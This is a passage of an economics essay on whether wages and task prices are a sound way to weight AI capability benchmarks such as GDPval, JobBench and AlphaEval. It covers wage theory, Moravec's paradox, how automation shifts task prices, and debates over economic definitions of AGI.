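Welfare value is how much society gains from better performance on a test. Improvability is how readily a company's spending raises the score, and noise is how much the score varies by chance. Risk aversion matters because a cautious company will not spend much to improve a score that might not rise. If two tests have the same welfare value, but improvability is three times the noise term in the first and a third of it in the second, their weights are three quarters and one quarter of that welfare value. The best weights for steering companies can therefore differ from the value of the work.

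Haupt and colleagues estimated welfare value from the same survey of workers that JobBench used. Workers rated from 1 to 5 how much they wanted AI to automate each task, and how much human involvement they wanted to keep. The researchers grouped the tasks into broad activities, such as scheduling work, and used a language model to match questions from several popular benchmarks to those activities. They found that the questions rarely involved activities that workers wanted improved, and that the mathematics benchmarks did poorly by this measure compared with others.

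Mathematics can be important even to workers who don't want help with it, because they may benefit from a bridge or a medicine that depended on calculations. Haupt and colleagues say that workers' preferences leave out consumers, students, scientific users, safety and long-run innovation, among other things. Weights based on those preferences would also fail the invariance test, since workers can change their minds while the models stay the same. Such weights are an alternative to wages for measuring importance, but they measure capability no better than wages do.

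JobBench uses workers' wishes more directly, to choose its tasks. Reporters most want help checking facts against source material, so one JobBench task has an agent compare water-quality records across several years. The corresponding GDPval task is to edit an article using sources that someone has already assembled. But pay still influences which occupations appear in JobBench, and workers' wishes don't affect the scoring, because the final score is a plain average over tasks.

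Asking people what help they want can also bring unpaid work into the measure. Head Topics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark* describes a test of everyday tasks that OpenAI introduced after Astra's release. The company consulted surveys of how people spend their time, asked around 4,000 people what help they wanted, and had about 100 users write tasks. Astra scored 80% overall, compared with 49.3% for GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. The tasks include finding a kindergarten after a move and planning meals for a parent with diabetes. People usually do these things for their own families without pay, so pay-weighted coverage would give them no weight. As with GDPval, though, OpenAI built the test and sells the models it scored.

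## Whether pay tracks how difficult a task is

A dietitian earns a professional wage for planning meals for someone with diabetes, while a relative who does much the same planning earns nothing, so pay can be unrelated to difficulty. For paid work, someone who defends wages as a measure needs to claim only that harder tasks usually pay more. The argument is that fewer people can do hard tasks, so those who can are able to charge more.

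A task's difficulty can mean the talent, training and effort it requires of a person, or how hard it is for engineers to build a system that does it. Employers have mostly set wages for people, so wages provide information about the first kind of difficulty but little direct evidence about the second.

### What determines a wage

Economists usually start with what one extra worker adds to a firm's revenue. Suppose a firm would take in another $50 an hour by hiring a fourth bookkeeper. It loses money if it pays her more than $50. If she could earn $20 an hour elsewhere, she won't accept less than that. Any wage in between leaves both sides better off, and where it falls depends on who has more power in the bargain:

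wage = next-best pay + bargaining share × (added revenue − next-best pay)

The bargaining share runs from 0 to 1. At one half, the bookkeeper earns $35. If several firms compete for her, the share moves towards 1 and her wage towards $50. If hers is the only firm in town and many people want the job, her wage moves towards $20.

Difficulty affects pay only indirectly, by limiting how many people can do a job. If few people can keep books, for example, firms use bookkeepers only for the most valuable work and have to outbid each other to hire them. Anything else that keeps people out of bookkeeping has the same effect on pay. Difficulty also doesn't raise pay unless somebody wants the result. Reciting ten thousand digits of pi from memory is extremely hard, but almost nobody will pay for it.

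### Licences, unions and working conditions

Occupational licensing restricts who may sell a service, which can raise its price. In *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (2016), the economist Morris Kleiner and three colleagues compared US states that restrict what nurse practitioners may do without a doctor with states that allow them more independence. Using insurance claims, they estimated that the stricter rules raised the price of a routine child health check by 3% to 16%. They found no sign of a difference in infant mortality or the cost of malpractice insurance. The check-up is about equally difficult in every state, so a capability test based on its price would partly measure the licensing law.

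Unions change the share workers get through bargaining. In *Unions and Inequality over the Twentieth Century* (2021), Henry Farber and colleagues used opinion surveys going back to 1936 and found that union households earned roughly 10% to 20% more than comparable households. Some of that gap may exist because unions form at firms that would have paid well anyway. To address this problem, John DiNardo and David Lee (2004) compared American workplaces where a union barely won its election with those where it barely lost, and found that the effect on wages was close to zero. The two results are compatible because a narrow win may give a union little power, but the size of the union effect is uncertain.

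Pay can also make up for unpleasant or dangerous conditions. Cleaning a window on the fortieth floor pays more than cleaning one at street level, though the cleaning itself is no harder. Alexandre Mas and Amanda Pallais tested this in *Valuing Alternative Work Arrangements* (2017) with applicants for jobs at a US call centre. They offered each applicant a choice between two versions of the job with equally difficult calls but different wages and conditions, and varied the offers at random. The average applicant would give up 20% of pay to avoid a schedule that the employer set at short notice, and 8% for the option of working from home.

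### Employers' power to hold pay down

An employer has monopsony power when it can cut wages without losing many workers. The standard measure is the elasticity of labour supply, which is the percentage of workers a firm loses when it cuts pay by 1%. If the elasticity is *e*, the wage that maximizes the firm's profit is:

wage = added revenue × e / (1 + e)

At an elasticity of 4, workers receive 80% of what they add. At 0.1, they receive about 9%.

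The lower figure comes from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for small payments. In *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (2020), Arindrajit Dube and colleagues analysed a large set of tasks advertised there and reanalysed five experiments that had varied payments at random. Both methods gave elasticities of around 0.1, although workers on the site can switch to another task in seconds. Elasticities this low would let clients pay as little as 9% of the value of the work, but clients might not use all of that power, so actual pay could be higher.

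This matters for AI tests because several take their prices from online labor markets. Most projects in the Remote Labor Index came from Upwork, and some of the prices for Baidu's office tasks drew on outsourcing platforms. Those markets involve larger jobs and more negotiation than Mechanical Turk, so Mechanical Turk's elasticity may not apply to them. Still, a low price on a platform could mean that a task is easy or that the workers have little bargaining power.

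Licences, unions and schedules mostly change pay by less than about 20%, while one occupation can pay several times as much as another. Within a country, they therefore make the ranking of tasks by pay less reliable but not meaningless. Differences between countries affect pay much more.

### The same programmer in two countries

Programmers in the United States earn far more than programmers in India. One explanation is that the better programmers emigrate. Testing this requires similar people to end up in different countries by chance. The US government unintentionally created these conditions in 2007 and 2008, when it used a lottery to allocate H-1B visas, which let companies bring in skilled foreign workers (Slate 2013).

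The economist Michael Clemens used the lottery to study programmers at one Indian software firm. Because chance decided who went, the people who left and the people who stayed should have been equally able on average. They also belonged to the same work teams, used the same technology and wrote software that clients could buy from anywhere. *The Roots of Global Wage Gaps* (Clemens, 2010) finds that working outside India raised the same worker's pay sixfold. The published version, *Why Do Programmers Earn More in Houston Than Hyderabad?* (2013), concludes that skill, technology and how easily the product can be traded together explain "much less than half" of the earnings gap.

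These workers don't seem to be paid exceptionally well once they arrive, either. Hegarty and Mehra (2026) estimate that workers likely to hold H-1B visas earn 2.8% more than domestic workers in the same high-skilled occupations. By other estimates, H-1B workers earn about 15% less than comparable Americans. Both differences are tiny compared with a sixfold one, so the visa holders earn roughly the local rate.

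The study covers one firm in one industry, and the interpretation of its result depends on how competitive that industry is. If competition forces firms to pay workers the value they add, the result implies that an hour of the same person's work is worth more in the United States, perhaps because customers and colleagues are nearby. Clemens favours this reading, and attributes about three quarters of the productivity gap between workers in India and in the richest countries to location. The barrier to moving also keeps the pay gap wide, because without it more programmers would go where pay is higher. *The place premium* (2008), which Clemens wrote with two colleagues, describes the part of such gaps that migration policy creates as one of the largest price distortions left in any global market. Neither explanation attributes the sixfold difference in pay to the difficulty of the work.

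If every wage in one country is six times the wage for the same work in another, economic coverage is the same in both, because the factor of six cancels out of the numerator and denominator. International pay gaps distort dollar totals and tests that mix prices from several countries. They distort coverage only when the relative pay of different tasks also varies between countries, as it does to some extent.

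### Measured skill and earnings

The best evidence for a link between pay and difficulty comes from the Programme for the International Assessment of Adult Competencies (PIAAC), a survey that tests adults' skills and records their earnings. In *Returns to Skills around the World*, Hanushek, Schwerdt and colleagues (2013) compared the numeracy scores of workers in their prime earning years with their wages. On average, workers who scored one standard deviation higher earned 18% more. (In a bell-shaped distribution, someone one standard deviation above average scores higher than 84% of people.) The result held across different measures of skill and earnings and for various groups of workers.

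Earlier research mostly looked at young American workers or counted years of schooling. In a version of the study that covers 23 countries, Hanushek and colleagues calculate that looking only at early careers understates the lifetime return to skill by about a quarter. Pay may follow skill more closely as employers learn what people can do. These results show that labour markets reward ability, and they count against the view that wages reflect only privilege and bargaining.

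Numeracy leaves most of the variation in pay unexplained, though. In a simple comparison between two quantities, the share of variation that one accounts for is:

share = (return to one standard deviation of skill / standard deviation of pay)²

Both figures are in logarithms, in which 0.18 is close to an 18% difference. If the standard deviation of pay is 0.5, someone one standard deviation above the average earns about 65% more, and the share of variation explained is (0.18 / 0.5)², or 13%. With the American return of 28% and a wider spread of 0.6, the share is 22%. Both spreads are illustrative assumptions, but any plausible value leaves well over half of the variation unexplained.

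That remainder includes luck and market power, but also experience, patience, skill with people, manual skill and everything else a numeracy test misses. Needing some of these also makes work difficult. The calculation measures how closely pay follows only one kind of ability, so the link between pay and ability of all kinds must be stronger.

The return to the same skill also differs between countries. The return to an extra step of numeracy is between 12% and 15% in eight countries, including all the Nordic ones, and 28% in the United States. Hanushek and colleagues found lower returns where more workers belong to unions, where employment protection is stricter and where the public sector is larger. Their 2016 paper, *Coping with Change*, extends the comparison to 32 countries and reports higher returns where the economy had recently grown faster, which fits the idea that skill helps people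 adapt to change. These are associations between countries that differ in many other ways. Still, such large differences in the return to the same skill make it hard to treat pay as a fixed scale of difficulty.

A worker's skill is also not the same as the difficulty of her tasks. A salary covers easy and hard tasks together, so PIAAC data can show that an accountant's ability raises her pay, but not which of her tasks require that ability.

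### Moravec's paradox

Even if pay matched difficulty perfectly for people, it might be a poor guide to difficulty for machines. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, and very hard to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He attributed this to evolution, which had refined the senses and movement over hundreds of millions of years but had produced abstract reasoning only recently. People find seeing and walking easy because they inherit the results of that long refinement.

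Moravec's paradox is also about supply. Nearly everybody inherits good eyes, hands and balance, so a great many people can clear a crowded restaurant table without breaking anything, and a restaurant can hire one of them for close to the lowest wage in town. Few people can do advanced mathematics, so employers have to pay much more for those who can. Wages therefore reflect how rare an ability is among humans. An engineer building a machine has to recreate what humans inherit, and may find the low-paid skill harder to reproduce than the highly paid one.

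This can make pay-weighted coverage look closer to complete than it is. Suppose the average wage is $40 an hour and an AI covers 90% of all pay. If the remaining work pays $12 an hour, it makes up a third of all hours. That work might also include the tasks hardest to automate, yet it can add only ten points to the score. Restricting the measure to computer work, as many tests do, removes much of the physical work to which the paradox applies, but it also makes the score less informative about the whole economy.

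The paradox is only a tendency, and robots may learn to clear tables before software learns some well-paid profession. But anyone who defends wages as a measure of AI capability can't assume that better-paid work is harder for machines. AI tests that include prices allow a rough check of that assumption.

### The same tasks at American and Chinese wages

*AlphaEval* contains 94 tasks from seven companies and values them at both US and Beijing wages. It adds 30% for benefits in the US, and 45% in China for social insurance and bonuses. For each field, the table gives the value of an hour of work, calculated from the low end of the estimates, and the average score of the 14 combinations of model and agent software tested.

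| Field | Hour at US wages | Hour at Beijing wages | Average AI score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement and operations | $86 | ¥208 | 61.7 |
| Software engineering | $65 | ¥124 | 56.3 |
| Finance and investment | $62 | ¥206 | 55.8 |
| Technology research | $60 | ¥150 | 62.0 |
| Human resources | $46 | ¥105 | 30.0 |
| Healthcare and life sciences | $44 | ¥126 | 38.6 |

AI scored lowest in the two fields where human work cost the least per hour at US wages, whereas it would have scored lowest in the best-paid fields if pay tracked difficulty for machines. In a typical procurement task, an agent chooses the cheapest combination of parts that meets every requirement from a catalogue of 2,000, and the best systems averaged 88 in that field. In a typical human resources task, it reads 24 résumés and picks six people to interview, and no system averaged above 39. Agents did two to three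 times better when the criteria were countable, such as years of experience, than when they had to judge something like leadership potential. Most people have a lifetime of practice at judging character, so the result resembles Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines often struggle with tasks people find easy.

Six fields are too few to establish a pattern, and the scores are not strictly comparable. The human resources score measures agreement with the company's interview decisions, and a second human recruiter might also have disagreed with many of them. The procurement score comes from checking an answer that is provably right or wrong.

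A claim such as "AI can do $100,000 of professional work" depends heavily on which country's wages are used. All 94 tasks together are worth between $154,000 and $231,000 at US wages, and between ¥391,000 and ¥570,000 at Beijing wages. At roughly seven yuan to the dollar, the Beijing figures are between $56,000 and $81,000, so the same work is worth nearly three times as much at US wages.

Relative pay also changes. An hour of software engineering is worth slightly more than an hour of finance at US wages, but an hour of finance is worth 67% more than an hour of software engineering at Beijing wages. Software engineering makes up 40% of the test's value in the US and 30% in China, while finance rises from 32% to 42%. This affects how three models compare when all run in OpenAI's Codex agent software. The last two columns show each model's score in every field multiplied by the low estimate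 of that field's value.

| | Average score | Value at US wages | Value at Beijing wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.45 | $86,000 | ¥213,000 |
| GLM-5 | 49.85 | $85,400 | ¥218,000 |
| GPT-5.2 | 47.59 | $84,200 | ¥218,000 |

Opus 4.6 ranks first at American wages and last at Chinese wages because it was weaker than the other two at finance. But the margins are only about 2%, so repeating the test could reverse the ranking as easily as switching countries. The best system overall, Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code, completes 71.5% of the value at US wages and 71.3% at Beijing wages. Switching wages therefore has little effect on the share of value completed in this test, though it changes the dollar totals considerably. The share would have changed much more for a system that was excellent at software and very poor at finance.

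### Whose wage to use

The choice of wage matters within a single country too. *AlphaEval* values its tasks at $154,000 using the 25th percentile wage in each occupation, and at $231,000, or 50% more, using the 75th. Using the 10th and 90th percentiles instead gives $128,000 and $289,000. If a task's difficulty set its price, wages within an occupation would vary less than this, though some of the variation must exist because better-paid workers do harder work.

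Researchers who want a single wage figure usually use the median, which is what the middle earner makes, or the mean, which is total pay divided by the number of workers. A few very high earners can pull the mean well above the median. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) calculates the value produced by an AI model called GLM 5.2 both ways. For the same answers, hours saved and energy used, the average value per task was $74.19 using median wages and $85.57, or 15% more, using mean wages.

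The median wage better describes what a typical worker would charge, but only the mean gives the right total when multiplied by the number of workers. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore used mean salaries in GDPval to calculate total pay in each occupation and median wages to value each task. They acknowledge that the median probably understates what their experts would cost, because the experts had 14 years of experience on average.

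*Joules-to-GDP* also shows how wages affect comparisons between fields. Its researchers ran GLM 5.2 on GDPval's open tasks and had another AI model judge whether each result was at least as good as a human expert's. The table shows five of their 13 occupation groups. The value column is net of the cost of running the model, and the last column is that value divided by the hours saved.

| | Success rate | Hours saved per task | Net value per task | Net value per hour saved |
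|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal care and service | 96% | 2.87 | $54 | $19 |
| Office and administrative | 38% | 1.11 | $24 | $22 |
| Healthcare | 28% | 0.74 | $44 | $59 |
| Computing | 80% | 2.59 | $186 | $72 |
| Legal | 60% | 0.56 | $55 | $100 |

"Personal care and service" here means concierges and recreation workers, with tasks such as preparing travel itineraries. The model succeeded at nearly all of these tasks and saved almost three hours on each, but was credited with slightly less money than for saving a lawyer about half an hour. It was credited with more than three times as much for computing work, which saved fewer hours. These differences are appropriate for estimating savings on labour costs, but would be misleading as a ranking of which tasks are hard for the model.

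This table also shows no steady relation between pay and success. The model succeeded at 96% and 38% of tasks in the two lowest-paid groups, and between 28% and 80% in the three higher-paid ones. The legal and computing figures rest on only five tasks each, so they could easily change with a larger sample. But neither this test nor *AlphaEval* supports the idea that well-paid work is reliably harder for AI.

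### Difficulty ratings in GDPval

GDPval is the most obvious place to test directly whether pay tracks difficulty, because its tasks have dollar values and experts rated the difficulty of each one from 1 to 5.

| GDPval's 220 open tasks | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty (1–5) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Dollar value | $94 | $175 | $386 | $4,114 |

The middle half of the tasks' difficulty ratings spans one point, while the middle half of their dollar values spans a fourfold range. Patwardhan and colleagues summarize the two measures separately, and there appears to be no published analysis of whether the tasks rated harder are also worth more.

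The experts judged tasks by the standards of their own occupation, so a difficulty rating of 4 from a lawyer and a 4 from an administrative assistant may not describe equally difficult work. Comparing tasks within an occupation avoids this problem, but GDPval values every hour within an occupation equally. A correlation between difficulty and task value would therefore show only that harder tasks take longer, not that wages rise with difficulty.

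Tasks that take people longer do seem to be harder for AI. In GDPval's original results, models did best against human experts on tasks that take people less than two hours, and their success rate fell steadily as tasks got longer. A task's dollar value therefore contains some information about how hard it is for AI, but this evidence is about hours and doesn't show that the wage adds any information. Hours can also be measured without prices. For the office tasks from Baidu, Zhou and colleagues recruited 20 people who had passed an interview and a trial, timed them working without AI, and averaged the times of the two fastest acceptable attempts at each task.

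## How automation changes the price of a task

When only people can do a task, its price depends on how hard it is to find someone able and willing to do it. Once a machine can do it too, buyers have an alternative, and the price comes to depend on what the machine costs. AI can therefore change the prices that researchers use as weights when measuring its capability.

### From the wage to the cost of the machine

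An employer has little reason to automate a task until a machine can do it for less than a person would. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) builds this choice into a model of the US economy, in which firms switch from workers to machines when a dollar buys more of a task from a machine. If machines improve gradually, firms switch when the two cost the same, so they save almost nothing at first. For example, a firm that pays a lawyer $100 for an hour of contract drafting switches when the cost of software that does the same drafting falls from $101 to $99, and saves a dollar.

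The larger savings come later, because machines improve faster than people. Jones and Tonetti estimate that this gap has been at least five percentage points a year. At that rate, the cost of doing a task by machine would fall twentyfold relative to a person's in about sixty years. They warn that their numbers are very preliminary, partly because they used ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks each sector had automated.

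AI could cut costs much more suddenly, because software can be cheap to run long before it is good enough to use. If a drafting system has always cost $5 to run and an update makes its contracts acceptable, the cost of the task falls from $100 to $5 at once.

The price clients pay may take longer to fall. The first law firm to use the system could charge $95 and keep most of the money. Once its rivals have similar systems, they can undercut it until the price is close to their costs. But if only one developer sells such a system, it could charge law firms almost as much as they used to pay lawyers, and the price to clients would barely fall. The lawyers lose the work in both cases, so the total wages paid for a task can fall sharply even if its price hardly changes.

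Computing is also only part of the cost, because someone may have to check the result. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model the cost of checking as:

checking cost = expert's wage × time until mistakes show / expert's experience

A mistake in a computer program may show up within milliseconds, while a mistake in an investment may take years to appear. Experienced experts can spot problems sooner, but they charge more. If their pay rises faster than their speed does, checking becomes more expensive.

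Suppose a lawyer who earns $100 an hour takes an hour to draft a document. AI can draft it for $1 of computing, but the lawyer still needs ten minutes to check it. The total cost is $17.67, so competition can cut the price to only a little over a sixth of the original $100. For the price to fall to $5, the lawyer would have to check the draft in under two and a half minutes.

In the invented economy of bookkeeping, contract drafting and care work, clients bought 20 hours of drafting for $2,000. If a machine did the drafting and lawyers spent ten minutes checking each hour's worth, they would work 3 hours and 20 minutes and earn $333 at the same hourly rate. They would have almost 17 hours left to sell to other clients.

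### Where the workers and the savings go

Pay in the remaining work depends on where those lawyers go and how clients spend the money they save. Suppose the AI's drafting costs $5 for each hour of a lawyer's work it replaces, needs no checking, and clients want as much drafting as before. They now spend $100 on drafting instead of $2,000. The lawyers move into bookkeeping and care work, which raises the hours worked there from 80 to 100.

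If clients spend their $1,900 in savings on more bookkeeping and care, $3,900 pays for 100 hours, and pay in those jobs rises from $25 an hour to $39. If they spend the savings on things that machines make, the original $2,000 has to cover 100 hours, and pay falls to $20. The former lawyers are much worse off either way, but the bookkeepers and carers could gain or lose.

The rise to $39 resembles the Baumol effect, although in the classic version machines make workers more productive without replacing them. Suppose a factory worker and a barber both earn $20 an hour, and new equipment lets the factory worker make 20 shirts an hour instead of ten. If shirts keep their price and factories compete for workers, factory pay could rise to $40. A barbershop that still pays $20 would lose its barbers, so it has to raise pay and charge twice as much for a haircut, although the barber works as before.

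The economist William Nordhaus found this pattern in US industries between 1948 and 2001. An extra percentage point of productivity growth went with a fall of about one percentage point in an industry's relative price, so industries that improved slowly became relatively expensive. But the Baumol effect doesn't explain every rising price. Robert Martin and Carter Hill estimated in 2014 that it accounted for only 23% to 32% of the increase in the cost of US higher education, though other economists have made both higher and lower estimates.

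When machines replace all of an industry's workers, that industry no longer competes with other employers for workers such as barbers. Pay elsewhere then rises only if people spend enough of the money automation saves them on work that humans still do. If wages rise, governments may have to spend more. In the model in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026), higher wages raise the cost of public services, while automating those services lowers it.

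The fall to $20 is a case of crowding, in which displaced workers compete for fewer kinds of work. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models crowding alongside the gains from better machines. When buyers can't easily replace one task with another, better machines raise wages by making workers more productive but also lower them by pushing workers into fewer tasks. The two effects eventually cancel out, and wages stop growing. When buyers can substitute tasks more easily, automation stops at a limit, and wages can keep growing.

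In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), wages rise early in automation and fall later. The outcome depends on how many very complex tasks remain. Wages collapse if there is a most complex task, because machines eventually reach it, but they can rise forever if there is always a large enough supply of harder tasks.

Workers can also move into some jobs more easily than others. A lawyer could probably retrain as a bookkeeper faster than as a nurse, so an influx of lawyers might lower bookkeepers' pay while nurses' pay rises. Automating contracts can therefore change the relative weights of bookkeeping and nursing, even if AI can do neither.

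### The three-task economy after the price falls

Holding all other prices fixed isolates the effect of a fall in the price of drafting. Contract drafting starts with half of all spending, and its price falls from $100 to $5. Its new share of spending depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly buyers shift towards a task when its relative price falls.

If the elasticity is *s*, buyers purchase 20^s times as much drafting as before, relative to other work. Each unit costs a twentieth of what it did, so spending on drafting, relative to other work, changes by a factor of 20^s / 20. The two amounts were equal to begin with, so drafting's new share of all spending is:

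share = 1 / (1 + 20^(1−s))

| Elasticity (s) | Drafting bought, relative to other work | Drafting's share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | 4.8% |
| 0.5 | 4.5 times as much | 18.3% |
| 1 | 20 times as much | 50% |
| 1.5 | 89 times as much | 81.7% |

If researchers weight tasks by current spending, the last column also gives the coverage of the AI that can only draft contracts. Its coverage was 50% before the price fell and could now be anywhere from about 5% to over 80%, depending on the elasticity, even though its abilities haven't changed. The system that does bookkeeping and care work covers the remaining share. At an elasticity of 0.5, its coverage rises to almost 82% because the price fell for the one task it can't do.

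The true elasticity for legal drafting would depend on why people want contracts. A company that needs one contract for each deal won't buy twenty just because they are cheap, which suggests a low elasticity. But people who now rely on a handshake might start using written agreements, which would raise the elasticity.

For the economy as a whole, the evidence mostly suggests an elasticity below 1. Nordhaus also found that an extra percentage point of productivity growth went with about 0.75 points of extra output growth. If an industry's price falls by 1% and its output rises by 0.75%, its share of spending shrinks, and the implied elasticity is roughly 0.75. At that value, drafting's share would fall from 50% to 32%. This estimate is only a rough guide, because industries are much broader than tasks and their output also grows for other reasons.

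Jones and Tonetti assume that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, and in a later draft they describe it as "substantially less than one". They cite Young's (2025) estimate of 0.4 to 0.5, but that is for substitution between capital and labour. Machines and workers can be perfect substitutes in drafting a contract even when a contract is a poor substitute for an hour of care, so Young's estimate can't simply go into the formula.

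Other prices probably wouldn't stay fixed either. If the Baumol effect doubled the price of bookkeeping and care, drafting would become forty times cheaper relative to them, and at an elasticity of 0.5 its share would be 13.7% instead of 18.3%. If crowding halved those prices, drafting would become ten times cheaper relative to them, and its share would be 24%.

Such price changes leave the shares unchanged only when the elasticity is exactly 1. The main model of *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* uses this value, so labour's share of costs depends only on which tasks machines do. At any other value, the share also depends on wages and the cost of capital.

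### When automated work shrinks as a share of spending

When the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, a technology can take over most tasks and still account for a minority of spending. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, models an economy that needs every task, so the scarcest ones limit output. People do some tasks, machines do the others, and machines become more plentiful over time.

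Two forces then work against each other. When machines take over another task, spending on automated work rises. When machines become more plentiful, whatever they make becomes cheaper, and spending on automated work falls. At an elasticity of 0.5, their formula becomes:

spending on automated work / spending on human work = (automated tasks / human tasks)² / (machines / workers)

One machine here is enough equipment to do one worker's share of a task. The table applies the formula to some illustrative numbers.

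| Tasks that machines do | Machines per worker | Automated share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 33% |
| 50% | 8 | 11% |
| 75% | 8 | 53% |
| 99% | 19,600 | 33% |

In the second row, machines are four times as plentiful as in the first but do the same tasks, and their share of spending falls by two thirds. In the last row, machines do 99% of tasks, but buyers still spend twice as much on human work as on machine work, because the tasks left to people are essential and each has become very expensive compared with the automated ones.

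Aghion and colleagues simulate an economy that automates a fixed fraction of its remaining tasks each year. The automated share of GDP rises from zero and levels off at about a third, so workers still receive about two thirds even as the economy approaches full automation. Once goods are automated, their share of GDP shrinks. The total automated share holds steady only because more goods are automated each year.

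The AI in the last row of the table could do nearly everything, but it would fail a test that required it to do most work as measured by current spending. Jones and Tonetti describe a more extreme path in which machines never learn a small set of tasks. Labour's share of GDP then approaches 100%, so the share of work that machines can do, weighted by spending, would approach zero even though they could do almost every task.

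These results depend on assumptions about both the elasticity and the pace of automation. Aghion and colleagues say economists don't know enough to predict whether automation will spread faster than the prices of automated goods fall. If it does, the automated share of spending keeps growing. Still, the current share can't be used to count the tasks machines can do unless the elasticity is 1.

### A moving yardstick and a circular one

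Critics of wage-based measures often combine two claims. The first is that the measure changes over time because the weights on tasks change. The second is that it is circular, because any work AI takes over stops counting as the kind of work the test is about.

Both appear in a blog post by the AI researcher Julian Togelius, *On the "economic definition" of AGI* (2024). He argues that if a technology outperforms people at most economically valuable work, that work will lose much of its value and people will move on to something else. He also imagines taking a language model, a computer and a big battery back in time to an economy of farmers. The model would have little economic value there, because it couldn't milk cows or harvest wheat and the economy could support only a few people who give advice. The example illustrates the first claim, since the model's abilities would be the same in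 both periods.

Whether the second claim is true depends on what counts as valuable work. Suppose an AI has taken over contract drafting in the three-task economy, its price has fallen twentyfold, the elasticity is 0.5 and other prices are unchanged. The two systems' coverage could then be any of the following.

| Which work counts | AI that drafts contracts | AI that does everything else |
|---|---|---|
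| Work people were paid for before, at the old prices | 50% | 50% |
| All work at current prices, whoever does it | 18% | 82% |
| Only work that people are still paid to do | 0% | 100% |

The second row changes but isn't circular, because contracts still count when a machine drafts them. The third row is circular. The contract drafter scores zero because it has completely replaced the people who were paid to draft contracts. The other system scores 100% although it can't draft a contract. The coverage formula gives this result whenever researchers use current wages and hours, because a task with no human hours has no wage bill.

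A circular measure, which counts only the tasks people are still paid for, can stay flat even when AI is progressing quickly. Suppose that every year AI learns to do a tenth of those tasks, and employers automate them by the end of the year. A survey taken just before each switch would show coverage of 10% every time, even though machines would be doing 65% of the original tasks after ten years and 88% after twenty.

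Two users of the online forum LessWrong disagreed about which kind of value the charter's definition of AGI should use. ParrotRobot (2025), in *ParrotRobot's Shortform*, wanted to count value after the economy has adjusted to automation. More than half of people in England used to work in agriculture, but it would make no sense to say that farm machines now do most economically valuable work. On this view, AGI will have arrived when AI still does more than half of the valuable work at the new prices and earns more than half of GDP.

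A user called robo worried that ParrotRobot's definition would overlook an AI that did all remote work almost for free in an economy where human manual labor was still valuable. Robo preferred to count value as people measure it today. If someone in 1800 could telephone 2025 and ask what share of the economy is mechanized farming, the answer would be tiny, as it would be for top hats. The caller might conclude that neither would matter much to humanity.

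ParrotRobot replied that people in that economy wouldn't say they had AGI, since AI couldn't do most of what they saw each other doing. Robo's definition would also be met if ordinary software gradually took over half of today's tasks over fifty years, which few people would experience as the arrival of AGI.

Robo's example shows a weakness in using current spending as a measure. Agriculture fell from 7.7% of US GDP in 1930 to 0.7% in 2000, but losing its farms would harm the country far more than losing its hat shops. A price measures what one more unit is worth to a buyer, and people who already have plenty of food will pay little for more. A small share of spending can therefore mean that a technology is unimportant or that it has been extremely successful. Using old prices would distinguish the two in this case, although fixing prices at one year creates other difficulties.

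ParrotRobot's definition better fits what people would notice around them, but it contains two tests that can give different results. ParrotRobot says that, in a simple model, earning more than half of GDP corresponds to doing more than half of tasks. That is true at an elasticity of 1. But in the last row of the table based on Aghion and colleagues' formula, machines do 99% of tasks and earn a third of income, so they pass the task test but fail the income test.

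Neither user's definition is circular, so Togelius's objection doesn't defeat every economic definition. He also argues that people will invent new work in response to AI, and that it is "preposterous" to claim any technology would be better at whatever they invent. *Toward a Definition of AGI*, Dan Shipper's newsletter essay for Every, makes a similar point about jobs that people will do together with AI, and calls the charter's definition "an ever-receding target".

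History suggests that new work will appear, but it doesn't show that people will always be better at it than AI. If an AI could learn a new job as quickly and cheaply as a person, new jobs wouldn't protect workers for long. *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* (2025), a 4gravitons blog post defending the economic definition, describes AGI as a technology that can do so many tasks that human intelligence stops being economically viable. New jobs would delay that point only if people kept some advantage in them. Whether they would depends largely on how well AI learns, which ARC Prize tries to measure.

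Shipper proposes replacing the charter's test with one in which AGI arrives when it makes economic sense to keep an AI agent running continuously. This threshold also depends on prices, although he calls it immovable. Cheaper electricity could make even a mediocre agent worth running continuously, while a chip shortage could make a better one too expensive to leave on.

### Wages tied to the cost of computing

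In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo considers what happens once AI can do all valuable work. He assumes that computers can replace any worker with enough computing power, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, must keep increasing for the economy to keep growing. Supplementary work, such as crafts and hospitality, is valuable, but the economy can grow without more of it.

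Machines eventually do all the bottleneck work in this model, though people may do some of it alongside them. The wage of someone whose work machines also do is:

wage = value of a unit of computing × units needed to replace the worker

If the computing power needed to do an hour of an accountant's work could earn $30 elsewhere, hiring her for that hour frees up $30 of computing power, so competition sets her pay at $30 an hour. She still earns a wage even though a machine could do all her work. Restrepo also finds that wages are higher on average than before AGI.

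In Restrepo's model, pay for work that computing can replace matches its difficulty for machines, measured by the computing power needed to replace it. An hour of work that takes twice as much computing to replace earns twice as much. This happens because the cost of computing has replaced the scarcity of human skills as the main influence on wages. The results from *AlphaEval* and *Joules-to-GDP* show no such pattern today.

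Supplementary work that remains entirely human is an exception, because its wage is lower than the cost of the computing needed to replace it. Suppose replacing a potter would take $40 of computing an hour, but potters earn only $12 because so many people make pots. Nobody would automate the work. The low wage reflects the number of potters and is not evidence that pottery is easy for machines.

Labour's share of GDP falls towards zero in the model because computing power keeps growing, while the amount needed to replace every worker does not. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs at most 10^18 operations per second, and that the economy's computers might one day perform 10^54. Ten billion people would then supply about one part in 10^26 of the economy's computing power.

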